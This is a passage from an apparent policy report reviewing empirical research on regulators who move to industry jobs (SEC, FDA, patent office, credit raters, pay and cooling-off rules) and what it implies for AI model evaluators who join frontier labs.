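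To separate these explanations, Shive and Forster looked at what happened after the hire. In the next quarter, the firm-specific part of its share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level. The firm also borrowed less relative to its size, partly by paying smaller dividends. Most of these effects were stronger for recruits from agencies that supervise banks' risks than for recruits from agencies that police markets, and they did not appear when the recruit's agency had not regulated the firm. Shive and Forster concluded that firms often hire former regulators to reduce risk, perhaps because the agency has asked them to. They found little sign of lighter enforcement or smaller fines in the two years on either side of a hire. But they could see only public enforcement, so they said only that any exchange of favours was "not flagrant".

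Emery and Faccio looked more broadly, at the careers of 420,153 senior people at 12,869 American firms between 2000 and 2018. In an average year, 51.8% of firms had someone in a top post who had once worked for one of 187 federal agencies. Many of these people had no recent connection to regulation. Among those who had joined their firm more than two years after leaving government, the median gap was 14 years, and the most common earlier positions were military ones or had titles such as "officer". Only 17.8% of firms had a senior recruit who had arrived within two years of leaving an agency, and under 1% had one from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

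Only recruits who had recently left government seem to have brought their new employers more business. In the years after such a hire, a firm's chance of winning a contract from the recruit's old agency was 74% to 87% higher than three or more years before the hire. Firms that hired people who had been out of government for longer saw no such rise. Emery and Faccio infer that firms were hiring for up-to-date knowledge or contacts. Firms were also 75% more likely to win a contract in the year before the hire, as one would expect if the job were a reward. But this pattern was no stronger for the most powerful officials, who could have done the firm the biggest favours.

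The government seems to have paid for some of this advantage. After hiring a former official, firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and when they did, the price increases were 24% larger. This happened mostly with simpler contracts, so more complicated work is an unlikely explanation. AI labs also sell to governments, so a lab could profit in the same way from hiring an official who had never tested or regulated a model.

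### Former officials in the AI industry

Two recent counts cover AI, but neither isolates the people who test frontier models. *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (October 2026), from the Washington research institute Brookings, follows 27 former chief AI officers, who managed federal agencies' own use of AI. It found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers and seldom redirected them. Duchin and Wang similarly found that many agency heads returned to a sector they knew. But the Brookings sample is small, and each person accounts for nearly four percentage points. Chief AI officers may also have little to do with the frontier labs except as customers, so the finding is weak evidence about testers who have spent two years looking for faults in the labs' models.

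The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) gives a much larger number. By August 2026 the group, which campaigns against corporate influence on the executive branch, had found more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials working in the AI industry. Its staff searched for former senior officials who now worked for AI companies or sat on their boards, then checked their histories against professional biographies and government records.

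The tracker is openly a campaigning tool. The group chose Democrats because they are likely to hold power in a future Democratic administration, and it presents the hires as a way for AI companies to gain political influence. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), the group's newsletter, calls the revolving door "another tool in the AI industry's toolbox". The group acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed out some officials who had meant to stay in government, but argues that they could have found work outside AI. The campaigning purpose doesn't make the names wrong, and anyone can check them, but it does mean that the group was looking for officials who had joined AI companies and had no reason to count those who had not.

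The tracker's definition of the industry is also very broad. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, it covers chip makers, defence companies, lobby groups, start-ups, consultancies with AI clients and investment firms that prominently back AI start-ups. A former White House adviser at a venture capital firm counts the same as a model tester who joined a lab. There is also no total number of senior former officials to compare the 100 with. The share who went into AI would be 10% if 1,000 former officials met the group's test of seniority, but 2.5% if 4,000 did. The tracker is most useful as a list of names to investigate. Moves between labs and AI institutes need to be examined individually because they involve so few people.

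### Why a count does not show that decisions changed

The number of officials who leave for firms they used to oversee doesn't show whether the prospect of those jobs gives officials a reason to be strict or lenient. If 30 of an agency's 100 officials leave for such firms, the count is the same whether the firms hired the 30 who found the most faults, which would reward strictness, or the 30 who found the fewest, which would reward leniency.

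A low count does not show that oversight is good either. Suppose that at a third agency all 100 officials go easy on firms in the hope of a job, and only two get one. That agency would have the fewest departures of the three and possibly the worst oversight, because the other 98 officials were lenient too. A career count measures only the chance of an industry job, which did not by itself change behaviour in the small model of effort.

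Kanter and Carpenter accept this limit. They call for research into how these moves affect "agency decision making" and say the revolving door is not a problem in itself, according to *One-third of HHS appointees hop to industry jobs, raising conflict-of-interest concerns* (Becker's Hospital Review).

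## Do officials who later join industry decide differently?

To answer this, researchers must match officials' later careers with the decisions they made in government, which requires records that name the person responsible for each decision. Such records exist for trial lawyers at the SEC, drug reviewers at the FDA and examiners at the US patent office. Researchers have also studied analysts at private credit rating agencies, who rate securities for banks and companies that may later employ them. The results are mixed. SEC lawyers who went on to firms that often defend companies had been tougher than their colleagues, but patent examiners had been easier on the law firms that later hired them.

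### Trial lawyers at the SEC

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied 284 civil cases over false accounting that the SEC brought between 1990 and 2007. They published the work a year later as *The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes*. Court records name the lawyers on each case, and the researchers traced the careers of 336 of them through legal directories, LinkedIn and letters that former staff had filed with the SEC. By 2011, 196 were still at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere.

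It is hard to tell which of these lawyers were tough, because about 93% of the cases settled, and a settlement can mean that either the SEC or the company gave way. The researchers therefore used three other measures. The first was the money the SEC collected, which had a median of $84,000 and was zero in a quarter of the observations. The second was whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, since the SEC can refer cases to the Department of Justice. The third was whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Executives fight such charges hard, and they have influence over who gets hired.

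On these measures, lawyers who left for law firms differed from everyone else only in collecting more money in cases where the SEC collected any. The difference was clearer when deHaan and colleagues scored the firms these lawyers joined by how often each had defended a client in their sample. Compared with lawyers whose new firm was in the middle on this score, those whose firm was at the 75th percentile had collected 28% more money. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve a charge against the chief executive.

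The researchers concluded that the human capital hypothesis, that lawyers work harder to improve their job prospects, fits best. But able lawyers might get better results and better job offers without working any harder. The result held when the researchers controlled for each lawyer's law school, experience and estimated likelihood of leaving, but those are rough measures of ability. The researchers argue that the difference hardly matters, because the SEC got tougher enforcement either way. It does matter to a government considering a ban on such moves. A ban would reduce the effort of current lawyers if ambition was making them work harder, whereas if they were simply able, the harm would come from making such lawyers harder to recruit.

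Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, examined the study's measures of the pull of an outside job and the quality of oversight, and judged its limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions". Both measures have problems, though that judgment is harsher than the evidence requires. The SEC sometimes waives a penalty to spare shareholders who were themselves victims of the fraud, so a small sum doesn't necessarily mean that the SEC's lawyer was lenient. The score for law firms counts only the accounting cases in the sample. When deHaan and colleagues used a ranking of law firms by prestige instead, the link with the money collected was no longer statistically significant, though the other two results mostly held.

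A larger gap is that the SEC doesn't publish the investigations it drops. Suppose two lawyers each investigate ten companies, five of which deserve charges. The strict lawyer brings all five cases, while the lenient one brings only the two worst and wins heavy penalties in both. In the data, the lenient lawyer looks tougher. *Dangerous Liaisons*, by the American watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, made this complaint about an academic study of SEC enforcement, saying it examined "only a sliver" of the agency's work and left out dropped investigations. Two things make the problem less serious here. Most of the lawyers in the sample probably belonged to the unit that takes over once the SEC has decided to bring charges, so they may have had little say in which cases to drop. And deHaan and colleagues looked separately at scandals with heavy press coverage, where the SEC could hardly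 avoid acting, and found no sign that lawyers hoping to join a law firm had been softer.

They also looked for leniency where the temptation should be strongest. They ran fifteen main tests, covering five situations and the three measures. Three pointed towards rent-seeking. Among lawyers at the Washington headquarters, who have the best access to senior officials, the link between joining a specialist firm and criminal proceedings was weaker. Payments were lower when the defence firm employed more former SEC lawyers, and lawyers in their last year at the SEC were less likely to charge the chief executive. One test pointed the other way, with more criminal proceedings against local companies, and eleven showed no clear effect. The last-year result is especially doubtful. Only 15 of the lawyers who left had cases both in that year and earlier, and the researchers found no difference when they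 compared each lawyer's late cases with their own earlier ones.

Nobody in the sample joined a law firm they had faced in court, so the study is evidence of how lawyers behaved in general, but almost none of how they would treat a future employer.

The same study also found that lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms got much the same results as other lawyers, although the researchers could find earlier careers for only 195 of the 666 lawyer-case pairings. However, in more recent research on a different part of the SEC, Matthew Kubic and Sara Toynbee found that staff who review companies' accounts were less likely to flag errors in some revolving-door situations, according to the McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. The school suggests that a cooling-off period for newly hired regulators might help.

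Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, doubt that trial lawyers are the right people to study. They point out that SEC staff work together and several levels of management review their work, so it is difficult for one person to favour a firm. The directors of the SEC's five main operations have much more freedom because they set the agenda and shape the discussion of what enforcement is for. If Cox and Thomas are right, a study of trial lawyers could find them all diligent even if a director had steered the whole division away from a type of case.

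SEC lawyers can also leave for plaintiffs' firms, which sue companies on behalf of investors and others. Platt (2021) describes the professional, financial and non-financial attractions of that work. A lawyer who hopes to join such a firm gains nothing by going easy on companies. deHaan and colleagues would have counted anyone who took this route as joining a law firm with no record of defending clients against the SEC, so some of the people they used as a benchmark may have had their own career reasons to be tough.

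### Drug reviewers before and after they leave

Bien and Prasad's list of 55 FDA reviewers could not show whether those who joined the drug industry had reviewed drugs differently. *The FDA Revolving Door* (Yang, 2023), a doctoral dissertation in accounting, tried to find out with a much larger sample. Yang collected reviewers' names from the FDA's published documents on new drugs and looked for their careers on LinkedIn. The final data cover 724 reviewers and 1,121 applications that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2019. Of the reviewers, 142 had left for companies that submitted drugs in those years.

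Yang compared reviewers who later joined the industry with other reviewers of drugs from the same company. The future industry employees were no more likely to be on teams that approved a drug at the first attempt. Their reviews took about 2.9% longer, which Yang converts into 15 days from the average review of 489 days. For the median review of 311 days, the difference is nine days. The drugs they reviewed went on to receive about 10% more reports of harmful side effects, although this difference is only weakly significant with all of Yang's controls. Yang interprets the extra time as effort and the extra side-effect reports as a sign of less rigorous review.

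The pattern differed by seniority. Junior reviewers who later joined the industry had reviews that ran nearly 5% longer than their junior colleagues', and their drugs had no more side effects. Supervisors and team leaders who later left had reviews no longer than those of other senior staff, but their drugs drew about 17% more side-effect reports. Yang argues that each group shows employers what it can most easily show. Junior reviewers have time to be thorough but little power to push a weak drug through, while supervisors have the power but not the time.

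Only 32 of the 7,352 reviewer-application pairings in the sample involved a company that later hired the reviewer, so Yang used geography to guess which companies each reviewer might have wanted to join. Reviews took longer, and side effects were more common, when the applicant was located near the reviewer's eventual first employer. Both patterns also appeared for companies near the college of a reviewer who later joined the industry, but not for companies near the college of a reviewer who didn't, which makes simple affection for one's home region an unlikely explanation.

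The main difficulty is that Yang measured outcomes for each application rather than each reviewer. The typical team had six members, all of whom are assigned the same review time and side-effect count, so a manufacturing problem counts against a statistician who checked one trial. Drug complexity could also explain the results without either hypothesis, since complicated drugs take longer to review and may cause more side effects, and companies may prefer to hire people who have worked on them. Yang controlled for the type of application, team size and the number of Medicare patients who took the drug, but could not assign drugs to reviewers at random.

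Like Bien and Prasad, Yang could study only drugs that won approval, so we can't tell whether reviewers who later joined industry were less willing to reject a drug for good. Yang could also match fewer than half of the 1,738 reviewers named in the documents to a reliable LinkedIn profile, and people who went into industry are probably easier to find there than people who stayed in government.

Yang then followed the companies that hired former reviewers. Companies with more months of FDA review experience on staff were more likely to win approval at the first attempt, and their new drugs drew fewer reports of side effects, but their reviews were no shorter. The benefits again depended on the reviewers' seniority. Junior reviewers' experience was associated with safer drugs, as one would expect if they brought technical knowledge. For senior reviewers, more experience was associated with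 more approvals at the first attempt but no clear improvement in the drugs.

Yang credits the senior staff with knowing how to steer an application through the process, and says the tests offer no evidence that they influenced former colleagues. But the tests offer little evidence against such influence, because either procedural skill or influence would get a company more approvals without better drugs. The comparison also cannot rule out that companies hired former reviewers while improving their research in other ways.

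### Patent examiners and the firms that later hired them

Patent examiners offer a much cleaner test. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched the examiners behind just over a million decisions on American patent applications, made between 2001 and 2016, to official lists of patent lawyers and agents. About 7% of the applications had gone to examiners who later left to become patent lawyers or agents, nearly always at a law firm that files patents for clients.

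The patent office sorts applications by technology and then assigns them almost at random within a small group of specialist examiners, so an examiner cannot simply pick strong applications from a favourite firm. A supervisor has to approve a junior examiner's decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a "rubber stamp". The law firm knows who made the decision because the examiner's name appears on the cover sheet of every letter.

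Patent examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. An examiner who would normally grant 67 applications in 100 would grant 76 to 79 from a future employer. The lower figure comes from the strictest comparison, which allows for some examiners being generous to everyone and some law firms submitting better applications. Examiners who later left were also more generous to all firms, by about 4.5 percentage points, but Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to treat that as capture.

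Several findings by Tabakovic and Wollmann count against the explanation that examiners granted a firm's patents because they liked its work and later applied for a job there for the same reason. Examiners cannot know which firm will have a vacancy, so one who wants a job in Chicago has a reason to please every Chicago firm. Leaving out the firms that did the hiring, the study found that examiners' grant rate was about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. Examiners were also more generous to firms near the place where they had studied, which predicts where they will look for work and was settled before they examined any patents. Examiners who stayed in government showed no such pattern. Leniency was also greatest in years when firms were hiring, although an examiner's sincere opinion of a firm should not depend on the job market.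 Law firms hired three times as many examiners in a good year like 2005 as in 2009.

Tabakovic and Wollmann's most persuasive evidence is their test of patent quality. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers should have been at least as good as others if those firms simply had better inventions, but worse on average if the examiners had applied a lower standard. Measured by how often later patents cited them, they were worse. They received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which is two or three fewer than the average of about 12. The examiners also left these patents broader, striking out 1.42 fewer claims (the numbered statements that define what a patent protects), according to the paper's appendix.

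Citations are a crude measure of an invention's value, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason why the same examiners would grant worse patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. The data cannot show that examiners and firms struck a bargain. The paper stresses that unspoken understandings, or even politeness towards a likely colleague, would produce the same pattern. It also declines to recommend a ban on examiners joining these firms, because the hope of a law firm job might attract better people to the patent office or make them work harder, and its comparison cannot measure either benefit.

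### Two studies of credit ratings

Credit rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Their analysts often leave to work for the banks and companies whose debt they have rated. Two studies of these moves seem at first to contradict each other.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared credit analysts' ratings of companies with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they changed jobs, and those ratings became a poorer guide to the companies' credit quality as the market judged it. The paper found no inflation in the same analysts' ratings of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly 10% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary, and call it modest.

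*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's and 24,406 ratings they gave between 2000 and 2009 to securities built from pools of loans. Later, 27% of them joined a prestigious investment bank that put such securities together. A separate team at Moody's corrects ratings that turn out to be wrong, so Kempf measured each analyst's accuracy by the size of these corrections. Among analysts who rated the same kind of product at the same time, those who were one standard deviation more accurate were 78% more likely to get a job at one of the banks.

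Kempf then asked whether the prospect of a bank job had made the analysts more accurate. She compared each analyst's accuracy at different times, which removes any fixed difference in ability. She used two kinds of event that change an analyst's chances of moving without changing the analyst's ability. These were sudden changes in the banks' demand for staff, and recent moves to banks by analysts who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other products. A rise of one standard deviation in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. The SEC study could not separate effort from ability, so this is the strongest evidence that the hope of an outside job can make people do better work.

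But Kempf found favouritism as well. Rating a bank's deal optimistically raised an analyst's chance of a job at that bank, though optimistic ratings did not improve job prospects in general. In an earlier draft, Kempf (2016) reported that analysts who moved were more accurate than their colleagues, except on securities from their future employers.

The two studies differ mostly in emphasis. Cornaggia and colleagues focused on analysts' ratings of the companies that later hired them, and Kempf on everything the analysts rated. Suppose an ordinary analyst gets 20 ratings in 100 wrong. A colleague hoping for a job at one bank rates 95 deals from other banks and gets 10% of them wrong, then rates five deals from that bank and gets three wrong. The colleague makes between 12 and 13 mistakes in 100 ratings and looks much better than the ordinary analyst, despite getting most of the deals with a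 conflict of interest wrong.

Kempf's measure of accuracy could also miss errors that analysts shared, which matters for anyone who wants to copy it. She compared Moody's analysts with one another in the years before and during the financial crisis, when ratings of these securities proved far too generous, so the most accurate analyst at Moody's could still have been badly wrong. The comparison with other agencies would likewise miss any leniency that all the agencies shared.

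### When the prospect of a job leads to leniency

The five studies differ in what they could observe.

| Study | Who can check one person's work | Did decisions concern the future employer? | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues | Anyone who reads the court record | No | Tougher cases by lawyers who joined specialist defence firms |
| Yang | A team of reviewers and its managers | Almost never | Longer reviews by juniors, more side effects for senior staff's drugs |
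| Tabakovic and Wollmann | A busy supervisor | Yes | More patents, of lower quality, for the future employer |
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Investors, who can compare agencies | Yes | Inflated ratings for the future employer only |
| Kempf | Investors and a separate team at Moody's | Sometimes | More accurate work overall, but favours to particular banks |

The findings differ most clearly by whether the decision concerned the future employer. All three studies that could examine such decisions found some favouritism, though they differed in setting, profession and method. The studies that found good work looked at decisions about other firms, or at an average that mostly reflected other firms. Yang reports that Lourie found a similar pattern among analysts who recommend shares. In their last year in the job, they grew more optimistic about their future employer and more pessimistic about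 other companies.

Visibility seems to matter too, but the evidence is weaker. Leniency helps a job-seeker only if the employer notices it, and it becomes risky if anyone else does. A patent examiner's generosity is obvious to the law firm and almost invisible to everyone else, and the effect among examiners was large. Bond ratings are public, and investors can compare them with another agency's, which may be why analysts inflated them by so little. At the FDA, Yang found no effect on approvals, which a whole team decides, but a possible effect on the care that went into them, which is harder to see. However, patents, bonds and drugs differ in many other ways, and five studies are too few to isolate one cause.

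It is harder still to establish whether officials are hired for their skill or their goodwill. Tabakovic and Wollmann show that examiners were lenient to firms that later hired them, but say this leniency need not be the main reason firms chose them. Kempf compared the ratings of analysts whom banks hired with those of analysts they did not, and found that banks rewarded both general accuracy and favours to themselves, so an employer can hire someone for both reasons.

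A law firm that files patent applications minds refusals because each one loses it work and annoys a client, but a defence firm has little reason to resent an SEC lawyer's past toughness.

### Where an AI evaluator fits

An evaluator who leaves an AI institute for a leading lab will usually have tested that lab's models. There are so few leading labs that someone who stays at an institute for two or three years is likely to work on models from most of them. No SEC lawyer in the sample had faced a future employer in court, so the reassuring results from the SEC carry over poorly to AI evaluators. The evidence on patents and credit ratings is closer to their situation.

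AI oversight is also more like the patent office than the courtroom in that the lab can tell which officials pushed hard, but the public can't. It has no equivalent of the separate team at Moody's, or of patent citations that accumulate for years, for judging their work later. A dangerous ability that testers missed may come to light when people start to use the model, but if the testers had only a week with it, nobody could tell whether they had been lenient or rushed.

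In other ways the evaluator has less opportunity to favour a lab than a patent examiner has to favour an applicant. Several people work on each test, as on a drug review, and colleagues would notice if one kept skipping promising lines of attack. By Cox and Thomas's argument, the people with room to favour a lab are those who decide which risks to test for, when to stop and what goes into the summary. A clean report is also worth less to a lab than a patent is to a law firm's client, since most institutes cannot block a release.

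Labs also have reason to hire for skill, as the banks in Kempf's study did, so the credit analysts are probably the best guide to how AI evaluators will behave. An ambitious evaluator may be better than average across all the models they test and still describe one lab's results a little too favorably. AI has almost no equivalent yet of the plaintiffs' firms that Platt describes.

An institute could not easily detect such behaviour from its own records. To find an effect of 10% of a standard deviation, the size reported for credit ratings, it would need about 1,570 judgements by evaluators who later joined the lab in question and as many comparable judgements by others. This assumes the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real effect. An institute that recorded 50 judgements of each kind a year would need more than 30 years to collect them.

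## What happened when pay or exit rules changed

Rules on pay or later jobs that apply to officials regardless of their plans give a fairer test than comparing officials who left with those who stayed. Researchers have studied several such rules in American government.

### A salary line that reveals who values an outside job

A former US federal employee may never contact their old agency on behalf of a new employer about a matter they worked on personally. Senior employees also face a one-year cooling-off period, during which they may not contact the agency about any matter, or represent or advise foreign entities, though they may still advise an employer behind the scenes. The law defines "senior" by base salary. In 2021 the threshold was $172,400, and employees paid less than that were exempt from the cooling-off period.

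Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used this salary threshold to find out which officials cared about jobs outside government. They obtained nearly 22 million annual salary records, covering the whole federal civilian workforce from 2004 to 2021. Officials who wanted to avoid the cooling-off period would turn down promotions or accept smaller rises to stay under the threshold, so salaries would bunch just below it. If nobody did this, the number of employees at each salary would change smoothly across the threshold.

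For each agency, the researchers counted the employees in each $1,000 salary band. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands around the line, to estimate how many people those bands would have held without the rule. The curve allowed for the usual build-up of people waiting at the top of a pay grade. Anyone missing from above the line should have appeared below it, so the researchers extended the zone above the line until the number missing there matched the number of extra people below.

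Suppose the curve predicts 100 people in every band near the line.

| Salary | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $5,000 below the line | 500 | 640 | +140 |
| Up to $4,000 above it | 400 | 260 | −140 |
| $4,000 to $8,000 above it | 400 | 400 | 0 |

Fewer people than expected had pay between the line and $4,000 above it, so the most anyone gave up to stay below the line was about $4,000 a year. Of the 400 people who would otherwise have been in that range, 140 (35%) avoided it. The estimates for the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, are similar, at 33% and $4,000.

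Kalmenovitz and colleagues found statistically significant bunching of salaries just below the line in 33 of the 166 agencies they could test, including the SEC and several bank regulators. On average, about half the people in those agencies who would have been just over the line stayed below it, and the most determined gave up about $6,400 a year. The paper's abstract describes this as 49% of "the regulators" in these agencies, which is too broad because the method measures only people whose pay would have been close to the line. Only 4.3% of employees in the 33 agencies ever earned a salary in the $5,000 below it. However, the rule is mild, and an official who wanted an industry job with no contact with the old agency had little reason to avoid the rule.

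The SEC provides the best check on this interpretation. Its staff were exempt from the one-year rule until April 2014, and their salaries bunched below the line only after the exemption ended. The staff who bunched there had received nearly 30% more promotions than other employees who came within $50,000 of the line, and larger bonuses, so they were not weak performers who had missed promotion. They were also more likely to leave government, and those who left were about twice as likely as other leavers to become lobbyists, although very few did. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found that congressional staff also kept their pay below the level, 75% of a member's salary, at which a one-year ban on lobbying former employers begins to apply.

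This is good evidence that some officials protect their chances of an outside job long before they have an offer, but it does not show that they treat anyone leniently.

### Whether the officials near the line were more lenient

Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied 609 SEC enforcement lawyers whose salaries came within $5,000 of the rule's salary threshold between 2010 and 2017. From 2014, the rule made industry jobs less valuable to lawyers just above the threshold but not to those just below. Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, the lawyers above would then bring more cases relative to those below. Under the human capital hypothesis, they would bring fewer. They brought more relative to those below, including more fraud cases and more cases that the defendants contested.

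The result favours the rent-seeking explanation, but the lawyers could choose which side of the line to be on. The share below it rose from 64% to 94%, and going by the paper's percentages, the group above shrank to about 55 annual records after the change. The lawyers who remained above the line had accepted the cooling-off period, so they may have been the ones who meant to stay at the SEC and had always brought the most cases. If so, the gap would have opened even though no lawyer worked differently. The finding is also compatible with the tougher settlements that deHaan and colleagues found among departing SEC lawyers, since a lawyer can bring fewer cases and win more from each.

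Kalmenovitz and colleagues also compared whole agencies. The 33 with bunching had about 15% fewer paperwork regulations in force than the others, or roughly nine fewer than the average of 60, and businesses and the public spent 2.1 million fewer hours a month complying with them. The researchers interpret this as leniency. But this comparison involves no change in the rules, and the 33 agencies differ from the rest in many ways, such as being more independent of the White House and more often regulating finance. Fewer forms can also be a sign of better regulation.

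Duchin and Wang found the opposite pattern among agency heads. Agencies run by people with revolving-door careers brought 53% more enforcement actions a year and collected 486% more in penalties. They also issued 17% more rules, weighted by importance, and their rules were 45% to 60% more likely to be above average in complexity. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025), a later paper from the same project, suggests that such heads build up "bureaucratic capital", much as Zheng's theory predicts.

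Duchin and colleagues compared the same agency under different heads, which is better than comparing one agency with another. But presidents choose the heads and may pick someone with business experience when they expect an agency to be busy. Penalties are a poor guide to any one head's strictness, because a case can take years and one huge settlement can multiply an agency's annual total. The study also provides little evidence about testers and examiners, whose hopes of a job may affect them differently from their boss.

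### State laws on later employment

American states began limiting officials' later jobs at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, made this comparison for the commissions that set electricity prices, using data from 1960 to 1996. The laws covered large parts of each state's workforce and almost never mentioned utility commissioners, so concern about electricity prices probably did not prompt them.

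If commissioners had been favouring utilities in the hope of a job, prices should have fallen under the new laws. Industrial customers' prices did fall, by 5% to 9% in the first four years, but the effect then disappeared. Law and Long found no effect on household or commercial prices. They suggest that utilities eventually had to pass rising costs on to customers, or that the utilities found other ways to influence commissioners, such as campaign contributions. Large industrial customers may also have gained influence, since the laws did not necessarily stop them from hiring commissioners. Lower prices are an ambiguous sign of good oversight, because prices set too low discourage investment, as in Salant's model.

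Law and Long also traced 97 of the 129 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those whose state barred them from later working on their old cases had served about three years less than the others, in a sample that averaged between six and seven years. They were also 40 percentage points less likely to move to the private sector. One possible reason for the shorter terms is that every extra year in office adds to the cases a commissioner can't work on afterwards. Because AI has so few leading labs, a similar rule there could soon restrict work at every likely employer and encourage good people to leave early.

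The commissioner evidence compares people in different states, and its sample of 97 is small. Still, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) had already found that commissioners in states with these laws had less expertise. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures after such laws took effect. Legislators are very different from technical staff, but they too seem to count later earnings as part of the reward of the job.

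The evidence for cooling-off periods is more favorable in insurance. Emery and Faccio cite a 2020 study by Tenekedjieva, who found that state insurance commissioners oversaw insurers' finances more strictly where the law limited the jobs they could take after leaving office. The benefit may be easier to see in insurance than in electricity because a commissioner can be strict about an insurer's finances without holding down a price that costs will eventually push up.

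### Promotion and performance pay

An agency can also reward good work itself, so that its staff depend less on industry for advancement. Kalmenovitz (2021), in *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, studied the SEC's enforcement lawyers from 2002 to 2017 and measured how much each would gain from promotion to the next grade. The average gain was 23% of salary. Lawyers with more to gain brought more cases. According to LeBow College of Business' *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (2022), lawyers near the top of the range of potential gains were 11 percentage points more likely to bring a case than those near the bottom. Their cases also involved more defendants and more serious allegations, so they weren't padding their records with trivial ones.

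Lawyers with more to gain from promotion might differ in other ways, so Kalmenovitz used the SEC's move to a new pay scale in 2002. The agency rounded every salary up to the next step on the scale, which gave lawyers on almost identical pay different incentives. For example, if the steps are at $100,000 and $105,000 and the next grade pays $125,000, a lawyer on $99,900 moves up to $100,000 and can still gain 25% from promotion, while a lawyer on $100,100 moves up to $105,000 and can gain only 19%. Kalmenovitz found that lawyers left with a stronger incentive by the rounding brought more cases, though this test covers only a small part of the sample.

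Performance pay, which ties raises to an annual assessment, has increased staff departures. *Escaping Pay-for-Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2026) followed 30,000 staff at nine American financial regulators that adopted performance pay between 1981 and 2006, comparing each agency with others that had not yet changed. Staff took part in more rulemaking, about 60% to 68% above the average in the paper's latest figures, but voluntary departures rose by 43% to 57%. An agency that used to lose five in every 100 staff each year would lose seven or eight. A similar reform for the government's top executives in 2004 raised their departures by about 40%.

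Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. First, staff who worked harder became more valuable to industry, and those who left after the reform had starting salaries 53% to 69% higher than comparable leavers from other agencies. Second, government work became less appealing as pay grew less predictable and staff distrusted the assessments. Departures were concentrated where staff thought the assessments opaque and among people with few colleagues doing comparable work. Both conditions are likely in a small AI institute. The people who stayed tended to be those who had given up the most pay to join, so the reform led less committed staff to leave as well as more employable ones. The researchers could not judge the quality of the extra rules.

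### Higher pay at the SEC

Around 2000 the SEC was losing accountants, lawyers and examiners at almost twice the government-wide rate, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004) describes a 2001 survey in which these employees were overwhelmingly dissatisfied with their pay. The Pay Parity Act then let the SEC set its own salaries, in line with those of the bank regulators. The government's personnel office objected that separate pay systems would fragment the civil service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity*.

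Turnover at the SEC fell from 15% in fiscal year 2000 to 7.5% in 2005, which GAO credited to higher pay, a bigger budget and quicker hiring from 2003. However, GAO had no comparison group, and 2000 was the peak of a stock market boom. Lucca and colleagues found that more bank regulators leave in good times, so some SEC staff would probably have stayed anyway.

The SEC, one of the nine agencies that Chen and colleagues studied, also adopted performance pay in 2002. Its falling turnover does not contradict their result, because the SEC gave large across-the-board raises at the same time, which could have outweighed the effect of the new assessments.

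The SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, said full pay parity would cost an extra $76 million for the following year, according to Government Executive's *Lawmaker offers to broker deal with OMB on SEC pay raises* (2002). If the agency had about 3,000 staff, halving turnover from 15% prevented about 225 departures a year, at a cost of roughly $340,000 per departure prevented. That estimate assumes the raises caused the entire fall in turnover, and it ignores any improvement in the quality of recruits.

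### Special pay at the FDA

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 gave the FDA similar freedom for scientific and technical staff. It raised the salary cap to $400,000 and let the agency design its own pay system, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. By mid-2018 the FDA had drawn up a new pay structure for 38 occupations.

RAPS (2018) also reported that vacancies at the FDA's drug review centre fell from more than 900 in May 2016 to 650 in July 2017. The FDA told Congress that it first used the Act's new pay authority in February 2018, so the fall came before any of the higher salaries. The prospect of higher pay may have helped a little.

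In January 2022 GAO reported that the FDA had used its new powers to hire and keep scientists, doctors and regulatory lawyers, whose pay lagged furthest behind the private sector. The higher salaries also caused friction inside the agency, because some centres used the powers more than others and some staff were ineligible. Government Executive reported complaints that centres were poaching staff from one another. An AI institute inside a larger department could face the same complaint if only its engineers received special pay rates.

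In March 2025, after those audit findings, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 full-time jobs at the FDA, while sparing drug reviewers and inspectors. Public employers usually offer job security in place of high salaries, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that staff leave when government pay becomes riskier. Mass layoffs could therefore undo some of the benefit of special salaries, even among people who keep their jobs.

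### Higher pay or longer cooling-off periods

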